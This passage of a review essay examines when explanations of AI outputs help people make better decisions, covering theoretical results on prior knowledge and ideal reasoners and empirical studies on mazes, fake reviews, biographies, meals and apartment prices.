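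Chen and colleagues also use "Chicago" to illustrate relevance. In this example, people can see that the word should not count in detecting fake reviews, so an output that depends on it is more likely to be wrong. The two uses of "Chicago" call for opposite responses, because a reader who applies existing knowledge rejects the output, while a reader who is open to new knowledge accepts it and learns from it. The theory has no rule for choosing between them.

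Their recommendation that developers build information about the true answers and the model's errors into explanations would help with the choice. For example, an explanation could report that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature, so readers would not need to decide whether the word seems relevant. Theorem 2 does not apply to such an explanation, because the accuracy figure comes from comparing outputs with true answers, not from g alone.

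### Why debugging can succeed where deception detection fails

Chen and colleagues can use these ideas to reconcile two sets of results that seem to conflict. The LIME study in which non-experts improved a faulty text classifier used an emulation task, because people can tell what an article is about by reading it. They didn't know the model's rule, but an explanation can show it to them. Suppose a classifier correctly files a tennis report under sports and the explanation highlights the word "court". A developer who knows that "court" can also mean a court of law can predict that the classifier will misfile reports of trials.

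People trying to detect fake reviews, by contrast, cannot tell whether a review is fake by reading it. They can learn what the model does from the highlighted "Chicago", but they have no reliable answer of their own to compare it with. Chen and colleagues attribute people's limited performance with AI help on this task to a lack of useful intuitions.

However, the account of debugging goes further than the theorems, which concern one case at a time. In the tennis example, the developer knew the topic and saw the output, so by Theorem 2 the explanation could not help with that article. It was useful because the developer could infer something about other articles. Chen and colleagues discuss this general understanding in an appendix, where a person's intuitions change from one case to the next, but they prove no theorem about it. They also assume that the developer knows the true answers and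 will recognise a bad reason, which is less certain when nobody expected the fault.

### Learning from outcomes without prior knowledge

Suppose a model makes 100 yes/no predictions, and an explanation shows which of two features each prediction depends on. The explanation labels the features only "A" and "B", so nobody can judge their relevance.

| Main feature | Predictions | Right | Right if reversed |
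|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 24 | 36 |

Following every prediction gets 60 right, while following the A predictions and reversing the B predictions gets 36 + 36 = 72. To discover this better policy, a person only needs to find out after each decision whether the model was right and keep a tally for each feature, which the alien could do with strings of bits.

The person in this example has no prior knowledge of the task, yet ends up doing better than the AI and better than they could have done alone. They need the explanations because, from outcomes alone, they would learn only that the model is right 60% of the time, and would do best to always follow it. They also need the outcomes to know which predictions to reverse. Fok and Weld similarly note that a person who relies only on the AI's past accuracy cannot achieve complementary performance, because past accuracy gives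 them no reason to treat one case differently from another.

Theorem 2 excludes the example because it assumes that the output is the model's best prediction. In the example, when a prediction depends on B, the opposite answer is more likely to be right. Chen and colleagues allow H to change over time, so they could also reply that the tally becomes part of the person's intuitions. The corollary would then hold, but the knowledge would no longer be prior, because the person would have acquired it by using the system.

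Learning of this kind takes many cases. Even if B predictions were right half the time, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing 24 or fewer right out of 60. A person would need to see about 190 B predictions, or about 320 predictions in total, to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% threshold, that B predictions are right less than half the time. Alufaisan and colleagues gave each participant 50 cases. A clerk who uses the same system for a year and learns how its decisions turned out could easily see enough cases, but a participant in a one-hour experiment probably could not.

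Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, had a program do this kind of learning. They took a model that answers questions by picking words from a passage and gave it passages with an added misleading sentence. They then trained a simple classifier on 500 cases to judge whether the model's answer was right. The classifier's judgements were correct 70.3% of the time with LIME scores and 63.6% without them, compared with 62.6% when using the model's own confidence. On two other collections of questions, the scores added only about one percentage point.

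The classifier had no understanding of the questions, but Ye and Durrett used some knowledge of the task to design its features. They summed the LIME scores by part of speech and by whether a word was in the question or the passage, because they expected, for example, that a model which ignored the proper nouns in a question would probably get the answer wrong. The study shows that explanations can contain learnable information about a model's errors, but not that a learner without such guidance would find it.

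This is consistent with the proof of Guo and colleagues, which concerns an ideal reasoner who could work out from the input alone which predictions depend on B. A learner with a few hundred cases and thousands of possible words cannot do this, and so benefits from an explanation that reduces each case to a few numbers.

### Whether a model's output is its best guess

Much of Theorem 2's importance therefore depends on how often real models meet the assumption. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for an ordinary classifier used on data like its training data. If predictions that depend on B were wrong 60% of the time in the training data, training would normally correct them, so large and easily recognised groups of cases with an error rate above one half should be rare.

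They become more likely when people use a model on data unlike its training data, as Ye and Durrett did. A feature that predicted repayment in one country may predict default in another. An organisation may also set the model's threshold for reasons other than accuracy. A bank that refuses every applicant with a default risk above 20% will refuse many people who, according to its model, will probably repay, so a refusal is not a prediction of default. A loan officer who reads it as one could learn more from an explanation that shows which cases are borderline.

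Language models also depart from the assumption. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal computations whether an answer was correct, and compared it with methods that use only the probabilities the model assigns to words. They measured knowledge by how often a method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. By this measure, the models held on average 40% more knowledge internally than they expressed, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Using the classifier's scores to choose among the sampled answers gave accuracy 12% higher, in relative terms, than the models' default answers.

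These models contained information that could improve their own outputs, which Chen and colleagues assume cannot happen. But Gekhman and colleagues needed about 2,000 questions with known answers to train the classifier that extracted it, and they did not show anything to people. No user could have gotten the same information from a list of highlighted words. The result undermines the assumption for language models, but it does not show that any current explanation gives users such information.

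Even when a model always outputs the answer that is most likely to be right, some of its outputs can be more reliable than others. Suppose that in the example above, 36 of the 60 B predictions are right instead of 24. Now 72 of the 100 predictions are right, and reversing the B predictions would lower that number. The model is right 90% of the time when it depends on A and 60% of the time when it depends on B, but a "yes" or "no" alone doesn't show this difference. Someone who can judge these cases with 75% accuracy on their own should follow the A predictions and decide the B cases themselves. They would then expect 36 + 45 = 81 right answers, compared with 75 on their own and 72 for the AI.

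The person in this version has some knowledge of the task, so the corollary on complementary performance still holds. But they have no opinion about whether A or B is relevant, and they still learn something about model error that the label did not reveal. Theorem 2 rules that out too, so its claim about model error needs both the assumption that no other answer would be better and the assumption that the label contains everything the model can convey about how likely it is to be wrong. The second assumption is false for most classifiers, because they compute a probability and report only the more likely answer.

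Some explanations reveal part of the model's probability for a case. LIME's weights and a constant, for example, add up to roughly that probability. When a display shows strong reasons on one side and almost equally strong ones on the other, a reader can infer that the decision was close without knowing anything about the features. If people do better with the explanation than with the label alone, the reason may be that it revealed the model's confidence, which a single percentage would have shown more simply. Researchers can test for this by showing the model's confidence both to people who see explanations and to those who don't, as Bansal and colleagues did.

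### What the theory rules out

A fair objection to this view is that prior knowledge can explain any result after the fact. If explanations help, the participants had the right intuitions. If they make no difference, the participants lacked intuitions, and if they do harm, the intuitions were wrong. A null result can also come from too much knowledge. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the beer reviews from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, they found that the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own answers already reflected. Researchers can test the theory only if they measure knowledge independently of the result.

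The theorems are narrower than the claims people use them to support. They establish that some knowledge is necessary under certain conditions, but not that it is sufficient or that differences in knowledge explain why published studies disagree. If well-informed participants fail to benefit from an explanation, that counts against the broader view but does not contradict Theorem 2. Theorem 1 rules out even less, since it establishes only that explanations can improve understanding of a model.

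Theorem 2 implies that, under certain conditions, explanations computed from the model alone should not improve accuracy or the recognition of errors. Participants must know nothing about the features, never learn whether their answers were right, and see the model's output and confidence. The researchers must also have checked that no recognisable group of outputs is wrong more than half the time. A repeatable gain under these conditions would refute the theory. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment on guessing incomes does not directly validate the theorems. It does not test this prediction because all the participants saw explanations.

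The theory rules out a benefit, so it predicts a null result. In a small experiment, a null result would be consistent with both Theorem 2 and the small average benefit that Haag found. Only a very large experiment could tell the two apart.

The broader view becomes testable if researchers state, before they see the results, who should benefit from which explanations. To do this, they could first ask participants which features matter and in which direction, and record how accurate those beliefs are. Guo and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from people who see no explanations, then calculating how much useful information each explanation would add to those decisions. They argue that this calculation would have predicted the null result on the beer reviews. The calculation captures only the knowledge that people already use in their decisions, so it would miss intuitions that come to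 mind only when an explanation appears.

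## The view that explanations help only when they make checking cheaper

Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation, which leads to another account of the mixed results. It takes real people effort to read a case closely or check an AI's answer. On this view, an explanation helps when it reduces that effort enough to make checking worthwhile. When it doesn't reduce the effort, people skip it or treat it as one more reason to agree with the AI.

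### What an ideal reasoner could gain

Guo and colleagues define a decision task by the actions a person can take, the unknown state of the world, the prior probability of each state, and a utility u(a, s) that scores action a in state s. The signal, v, is whatever the person sees before acting. When a doctor is deciding whether to do a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease, and the signal could include a scan, an AI's output and an explanation.

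The rational benchmark is the average score of a reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility:

R_V = E_v [ max_a E_s [ u(a, s) | v ] ]

Someone who sees no signal has to take the same action every time and can score at most

R_∅ = max_a E_s [ u(a, s) ]

The value of information is R_V − R_∅. Nobody who has only the signal v can score more than R_V on average.

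In the biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The ideal doctor therefore orders a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%. Suppose half of all scans look suspicious, and that 74% of patients with suspicious scans have the disease but only 10% of the others do. Then 42% of patients have the disease, so without scans the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which scores 0.5. With scans, the doctor orders a biopsy for the suspicious half and scores 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62 on average, which is 0.12 more than without them.

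Guo and colleagues found a value of about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, in real hospital records with chest X-rays. They counted patients as ill if blood tests indicated heart dysfunction. They grouped similar X-rays because a reasoner who saw each image only once could memorise the answers. No doctors took part. The "human" decisions came from rules applied to radiology reports, and they left almost all of the 0.12 unused. Real doctors might leave less for an explanation to add.

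Proposition 1 compares a reasoner who has the input X, the output Ŷ and an explanation Z with one who has only the input and the output:

R_{X, Ŷ, Z} = R_{X, Ŷ}

The proof works because a program computes the explanation from the input and the output. A reasoner who has both could compute it too, so seeing it changes neither the probability of any state nor the best action. LIME samples at random, so two runs can produce different explanations, but this random variation carries no information about whether a patient is ill. But the result holds only if the reasoner has the whole input. A loan officer who sees only an applicant's income and job could learn something new from an explanation that mentions missed payments.

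Guo and colleagues describe two ways real people may fall short of this ideal. Some people perceive the case imprecisely, and an explanation may give them some of what they missed in a form that is easier to use. Others judge the probabilities correctly but choose carelessly, and comparing the explanation with their own view of the case may help them judge how far to trust the AI.

The size of R_V − R_∅ depends only on the task, so researchers can calculate it before they choose an explanation, then measure how much of it an explanation provides by itself. For the X-rays, Guo and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP (another feature attribution method), the most similar case with the same predicted label, and the most similar case with a different one. The similar cases contained more useful information than the attributions, but all four contained much less than the X-rays, so a doctor would still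 have to look at the image.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In one, participants looked for fake hotel reviews, and without explanations their decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the review or the model, so much of the benefit probably didn't come from the content of the explanations. The explanations may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is much better at the task. In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, the average effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

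In the last demonstration, a model audit, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones, and the auditor had to judge which of the two had produced a text. The explanation listed active features found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into patterns that researchers can try to describe in words. Three features contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people. Its accuracy rose by 2 points (1 to 3) with three features and by 4 points (3 to 5) with five. It left much of the available information unused, but people might use more or less of it.

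### Why Proposition 1 does not contradict Theorem 1

In the audit, even an ideal reasoner can learn from the explanation, because they don't know which model they are auditing. Two models can produce the same text from different internal activity, so the auditor can't compute the features from the input and output alone. The same difference explains why Proposition 1 is compatible with Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues, which states that an explanation can improve people's understanding of a model.

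Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant whose debts exceed half their income. The reasoner in Proposition 1 knows the joint distribution of inputs, outputs and true answers, and therefore knows which applicants the model refuses. This reasoner can predict without an explanation that the model will refuse an applicant whose debts are 60% of income.

The person in Theorem 1 doesn't know the model. They might think it equally likely that the model refuses people with high debts or people who have been in their job for less than a year. For an applicant with high debts and ten years in their job, they have a 50% chance of predicting the output correctly. If an explanation shows that debts decided the case, they can predict the output with certainty. If a correct prediction scores 1, the explanation is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to this person and nothing to the reasoner who already knows the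 rule.

The tasks also differ. In Theorem 1, people have to predict an output they haven't seen, whereas the reasoner in Proposition 1 already has the output and has to make a decision that depends on an unknown state, such as whether the applicant will repay.

Guo and colleagues also consider a person who knows nothing about how inputs or outputs relate to the true answer. This person has no grounds for judging the AI's answer or the explanation, so to help, an explanation would have to include something like the probability that the AI is right. This agrees with Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues.

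### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people choose how much effort to put in. A person given AI advice can accept the answer, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error.

A simple inequality expresses this trade-off. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, a right answer is worth b to the person, and checking takes effort that the person values at c. Checking catches and corrects a wrong answer with probability k. It is then worthwhile if

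k(1 − p)b > c

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents and checking always gives the right answer, then checking is worth an average of 10 cents per case. If solving a small maze takes 3 cents' worth of effort and solving a large one takes 15, a person without an explanation will solve the small maze and accept the AI's answer for the large one. A drawn path that reduces the effort of checking the large maze to 4 cents' worth makes the person check it. A description in words that reduces the effort only to 12 cents' worth doesn't change what the person does. An explanation therefore affects behaviour only if it reduces the effort of checking from more than 10 cents' worth to less than 10.

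Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this reasoning in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The simulated AI was usually 80% accurate, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. The main explanation was a line from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Result |
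|---|---|---|
| 340 | Drawn path or no path, in mazes of 10×10, 25×25 and 50×50 squares | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| 340 (170 new) | Drawn path or the same route in words ("left, up, right") | Less overreliance with the drawn path in medium and large mazes |
| 286 (31 new) | Paths that stop at the wall or turn blue after it | No overreliance with the blue path |
| 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
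| 76 | Pay that people would give up to get a path | People gave up more for paths in harder mazes, and more for drawn paths than for written ones |

In the largest mazes, the coefficient for the drawn path was 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76). This is probably a difference in log odds, which would mean the odds of following a wrong answer were nearly six times higher without the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a benefit in medium mazes but did not find one. Their estimate, 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08), is compatible with no effect and with one as large as in the largest mazes.

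The comparison between drawn and written paths is the most informative, because both describe the same route and differ only in how much effort they take to follow. The written path was no better than no explanation. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited everyone in the written group later and compared them with participants from the first study. Because participants were not randomly assigned to a drawn or written path, the two groups could have differed in other ways.

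The blue path eliminated overreliance, but only 15 people saw it. If each of them met three wrong answers, as the design implies, none of 45 decisions followed the AI's mistake. A true overreliance rate of about 6% would still produce that result one time in twenty. Participants also had less to check, because the colour change marked where the AI had gone wrong. A real system can rarely mark its own errors, because if it could detect them it could usually correct them.

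Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph saves little by adding up estimates for each ingredient. They attribute Bansal and colleagues' null results to a sentiment task that was too easy and to explanations for the law school questions that were too complicated. Without a measure of effort, this account is as flexible as the one based on prior knowledge, because one can attribute any null result to an easy task or a hard explanation.

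Their last study offers such a measure. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment until people were roughly indifferent between the two options. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 credits (10 to 28), or nearly 2 cents, more for a drawn path than for a written one. Researchers could measure the value of other explanations this way before testing whether they improve decisions.

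### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Fok and Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further than Vasconcelos and colleagues, arguing that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. They compare this with a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Similarly, a person can follow a path drawn through a maze much faster than they can find it.

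An explanation may let a person confirm an AI's claim but not refute it. If the AI claims that a maze has a way out, a valid path proves the claim, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't disprove it, because the maze may have another way out. How much an explanation helps also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect a path to the AI's chosen exit to be little help, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Showing the shortest paths to all three exits would make the comparison easy.

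The same type of explanation can let people check one answer but not another. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source can prove that Einstein was born in Ulm, but highlighted praise in a film review can't prove that the review is positive. An explanation can also help people check an answer without describing how the AI reached it. The sentence about Ulm would prove the answer just as well if the AI had guessed and found the sentence afterwards.

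To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people with explanations outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence also outperformed both. The pattern is very regular, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. The five successes also cover only four kinds of question answering and the mazes. Independent raters who hadn't seen the results could provide a better test.

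If explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check, many disappointing results were unavoidable. No explanation lets a judge check today whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, because the outcome also depends on events that haven't happened yet. An explanation may show that the AI's reason is bad, but then the person has to work out the answer without help and saves no time.

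Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. Even a general statement that a model is often wrong can lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. In one experiment, highlights improved the detection of fake reviews by 10 points. Guo and colleagues treat this as a benefit, but Fok and Weld list the experiment as a failure because people with the AI did not do better than the AI alone.

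### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also leave the explanation unchanged and make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgements. These can make people wait for the AI's help, have them decide alone first, or show them an explanation only when they ask for it. Participants in the experiment changed the ingredients of a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI.

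Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly compared with simply showing explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it also made people less likely to follow correct advice, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as a way to make blind acceptance take more effort. A person who has to wait or decide alone first has already spent some effort, so thinking carefully takes little more. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided alone before they saw the advice. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right about forcing, those studies may underestimate how often people accept an AI's answer without thinking when it appears straight away.

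If effort matters, people who enjoy thinking should check more often. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". In *To Trust or to Think*, people with a high need for cognition benefited more from forcing. But in the largest mazes used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the trait did not significantly change the effect of explanations on overreliance. They suspect that these mazes were so hard that nearly everyone was tempted to rely on the AI. In the medium mazes, an unplanned analysis found that explanations made less difference to people with a high need for cognition, as expected if they checked the answers anyway.

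Later studies also found little evidence that need for cognition matters. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide on eight loan applications, either alone, with the AI's answer, or with the answer and one of four kinds of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy or reported mental effort. In a separate 2025 study on job applications, where people could open several explanations on request, Cau and Spano also found no difference between the two groups in accuracy or overreliance.

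These null results do not rule out a moderate difference. If the loan study's six groups were equal in size, about 192 people saw explanations, with 96 on each side of the median for need for cognition. Groups of that size have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. Participants also saw all the information at once, whereas Cau and Spano note that earlier differences appeared mostly when people had to request explanations or make their own decision first. Millecamp and colleagues found that need for cognition mattered in a music recommendation task when users had to open the explanations, but not in a later study where the explanations were always visible.

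Another result from the loan study fits poorly with the effort account. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than other explanations, yet the counterfactual ones improved accuracy overall. When the AI was right, they also increased reliance and reduced reported mental effort. An explanation that people rate as hard to understand may still be easy to use for a particular decision, so clarity ratings are a poor measure of how much effort checking takes.

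### Two kinds of difficulty

In the mazes, explanations helped when the task was hard. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose one of five professions, such as surgeon or physician, for each. All saw an AI's answer, and 97 also saw highlights generated with LIME. The researchers analyzed 14 biographies that the AI had misclassified.

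To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked at how far people agreed when they worked without the AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone chooses the same profession and 1 if the five professions are equally popular. The 14 biographies had scores from 0.10 to 0.66.

Participants followed more of the AI's wrong answers as the biographies became harder. Highlights reduced this overreliance on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty increased (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The published odds ratios imply that the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60% of people agree on an answer. Above that, highlights seemed to increase overreliance.

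The evidence for this reversal is weak. The corresponding interaction for accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues also found no significant differences between the two groups when they analysed easy, medium and hard biographies separately. Their statistical model accounted for differences between participants, but not for differences between biographies other than difficulty. With only 14 biographies, one or two unusual texts could explain much of the pattern, and the p value for the reversal probably understates this risk.

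If the pattern is real, "difficulty" covers two different things, which Zhang and colleagues call complexity and decision difficulty. A large maze is complex because it takes more effort to solve, but it has one clear answer that anyone can recognise. A biography has high decision difficulty when it fits several professions, even if it takes no longer to read than an easy one. A drawn path makes the maze easier to check, but highlighted words cannot settle whether an ambiguous biography describes a surgeon or a physician.

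Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Parkes in which people relied on a decision aid because a task felt difficult, rather than because it was objectively complex. Chiang and Yin found that people relied more on an AI for unfamiliar kinds of cases, where they thought they would do badly themselves. Someone who expects to do badly has little reason to put effort into checking, even if the explanation is short.

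The benefit on easy biographies is also unexpected on either account. People could classify these texts by reading them, so the highlights saved little effort and provided no missing knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect. But the AI's wrong answers misled some participants even on the easiest cases, and the highlights partly counteracted this. These participants resemble Guo and colleagues' careless reasoner, who knows enough to decide correctly but doesn't always use that knowledge.

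### Where effort and prior knowledge predict different results

In the inequality k(1 − p)b > c, prior knowledge mainly affects k, the chance that a check catches and corrects an error. The explanation's design mainly affects c, the effort of checking. The two accounts therefore agree about an expert with a simple explanation and a novice with a complicated one, but disagree about the other two combinations.

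| | Prior knowledge decides | Effort decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, explanation costly to check | Benefit | Little benefit unless a lot is at stake |
| Novice, explanation cheap to check | No benefit | Benefit |

A radiologist who receives a long list of measurements with their weights may know which ones are relevant. According to the prior-knowledge account, the list can help her find errors, but according to the effort account, she will probably read the scan herself or accept the AI's answer instead of working through the list. The written maze paths are the closest existing test. All participants knew that a path cannot go through a wall, but the written path did not help them because using that knowledge took too much effort.

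A layperson can look at one highlighted spot on the same scan in a second, but cannot tell whether it is a tumour. Neither Fok and Weld nor Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect this explanation to help, since both accept that people need some knowledge to check an answer. Their account differs in how much knowledge it requires. Fok and Weld draw on research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on group problem-solving, in which members who cannot solve a problem may still know enough to recognise a correct solution. Similarly, a reader who does not know where Einstein was born can check the answer against a trusted source.

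Mazes and factual questions of this kind are not clearly emulation tasks or discovery tasks. People don't know the answer when they start, as in a discovery task, but they can recognise it when they see the evidence. The source passage also adds information about the true answer that doesn't come from the model, so its usefulness is compatible with Theorem 2. In the biographies, highlights took about the same effort to read in every case, but their effect seemed to depend on whether people could already tell what the answer was, which fits the prior-knowledge account better.

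A maze experiment could vary knowledge and effort independently. Researchers could add a rule that paths may not cross red squares, tell only half of the participants about it, and have the AI's wrong paths break it. They could then randomly assign drawn or written paths within each half. If the effort account is right, informed participants will catch many more errors with drawn paths, and a large bonus will reduce the difference by making them follow the written paths too. Participants who don't know the rule can't recognize these errors, however easy the path is to follow, so a bonus cannot have this effect on them.

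## Predicting what a model will do

In the maze studies, people could accept the AI's answer without looking at the explanation. Simulation makes that harder, because the question is about the model itself. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that this difference is one reason why studies mislead. It calls simulation a proxy task, because researchers use it as a stand-in for the decisions that explanations are supposed to improve. A proxy task forces people to attend to the explanation, while in a real decision they choose how much attention to give it, often very little. An explanation that takes effort to use could therefore do well when tested on a proxy task and badly when tested on real decisions.

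### The same explanations in a proxy task and a real decision

Buçinca and colleagues used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either listed the ingredients the AI had recognised or showed four similar meals, and everyone who was given explanations saw both kinds. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, 65 of them with the AI's answer and explanations.

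| | Ingredient list | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: people who preferred it | 38% | 62% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Real decision: correct when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |
| Real decision: people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |

When people made real decisions, similar meals helped them reject the AI's wrong answers (p = 0.01), but the proxy task results did not predict this. Stated preferences would have been a worse guide, since those who made real decisions preferred the ingredient list. People in the proxy task found the list more demanding than the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people making real decisions avoided this effort by following the AI.

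When 11 other people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as participants had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made people attend to them. But eight out of 11 could easily be chance, and these participants were mainly graduate students rather than online workers.

The two main experiments also recruited participants separately and paid them 2 dollars for the proxy task and 5 dollars for the real one, so the reversal in preferences may not come from attention alone. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely cause, but the repeats don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the pay.

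Everyone who did the proxy task saw explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind improved prediction. In the real task, 19 people saw only the AI's answer. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 74% for people who saw explanations (p = 0.02). However, 19 is a small group, and the analysis treated each person's 24 answers as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. This may be why the interval that Schemmer and colleagues calculated for the experiment included zero.

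### Simulating, following and correcting the same model

Giving the same people several tests removes differences in recruitment and pay. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) asked online participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predicted price. The two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same rounded price for 11 of the 12 test apartments.

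For each apartment, participants first guessed the model's price, then saw it, then gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. The accuracy of the first guess shows how well they could simulate the model. The gap between their own estimate and the model's price shows how closely they followed the model. The model's price was much too high for the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so a large gap there meant people had noticed something wrong.

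In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best (p < 0.001). They followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's prices (p = 0.5), although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better on average by copying the model. Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting the model. On an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who saw weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003).

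The evidence that error detection suffered depends heavily on this one apartment, which always came last and had no true price. But the harm appeared again when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The weights may have caused these results by drawing attention away from the apartment. Inattention to the model is a poor explanation, because everyone had to predict the model's price before giving their own. In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In a fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the difference between people who saw weights and people who didn't. Most people presumably know that three bathrooms are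 odd in a one-bedroom apartment. Random assignment made this knowledge about equally common in every group, so differences in prior knowledge cannot account for the harm, and the groups differed instead in whether people used what they knew.

More information did not always improve simulation either. People who saw all eight weights predicted the model's price less accurately than the other three groups combined, two of which saw no weights. Anyone with a calculator could have worked out the price exactly from the eight weights, but few people will do eight multiplications for each apartment. The effort account predicts this failure, unlike a theory about what people could learn in principle.

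### Learning from explained examples

According to Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues, explanations can help people predict a model's output without knowledge of the task. The theorem applies when people see an explanation of the same case they have to predict. With many methods, that test is trivial because the explanation nearly reveals the output, so researchers often explain some cases and test people on others. People then have to infer a general rule from a few examples, which the theorem does not cover.

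Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two such tests with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw a case, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then repeated the prediction with an explanation of the original output.

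The models predicted whether film reviews were positive and whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and anchors, Hase and Bansal tested a prototype model, which classifies a case by its most similar stored example and displays that example. A "decision boundary" method showed a series of edits that changed the output, and a composite display combined all four methods. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

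| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 (p = 0.01) | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 (p = 0.03) |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results with p values were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation worked, so this is weak evidence that LIME suits tabular data or that prototypes suit counterfactual tests. It is equally weak evidence that the others fail, since each combination of method and data had only about four participants and most of the 95% intervals extended 8 to 12 points on either side of the estimate.

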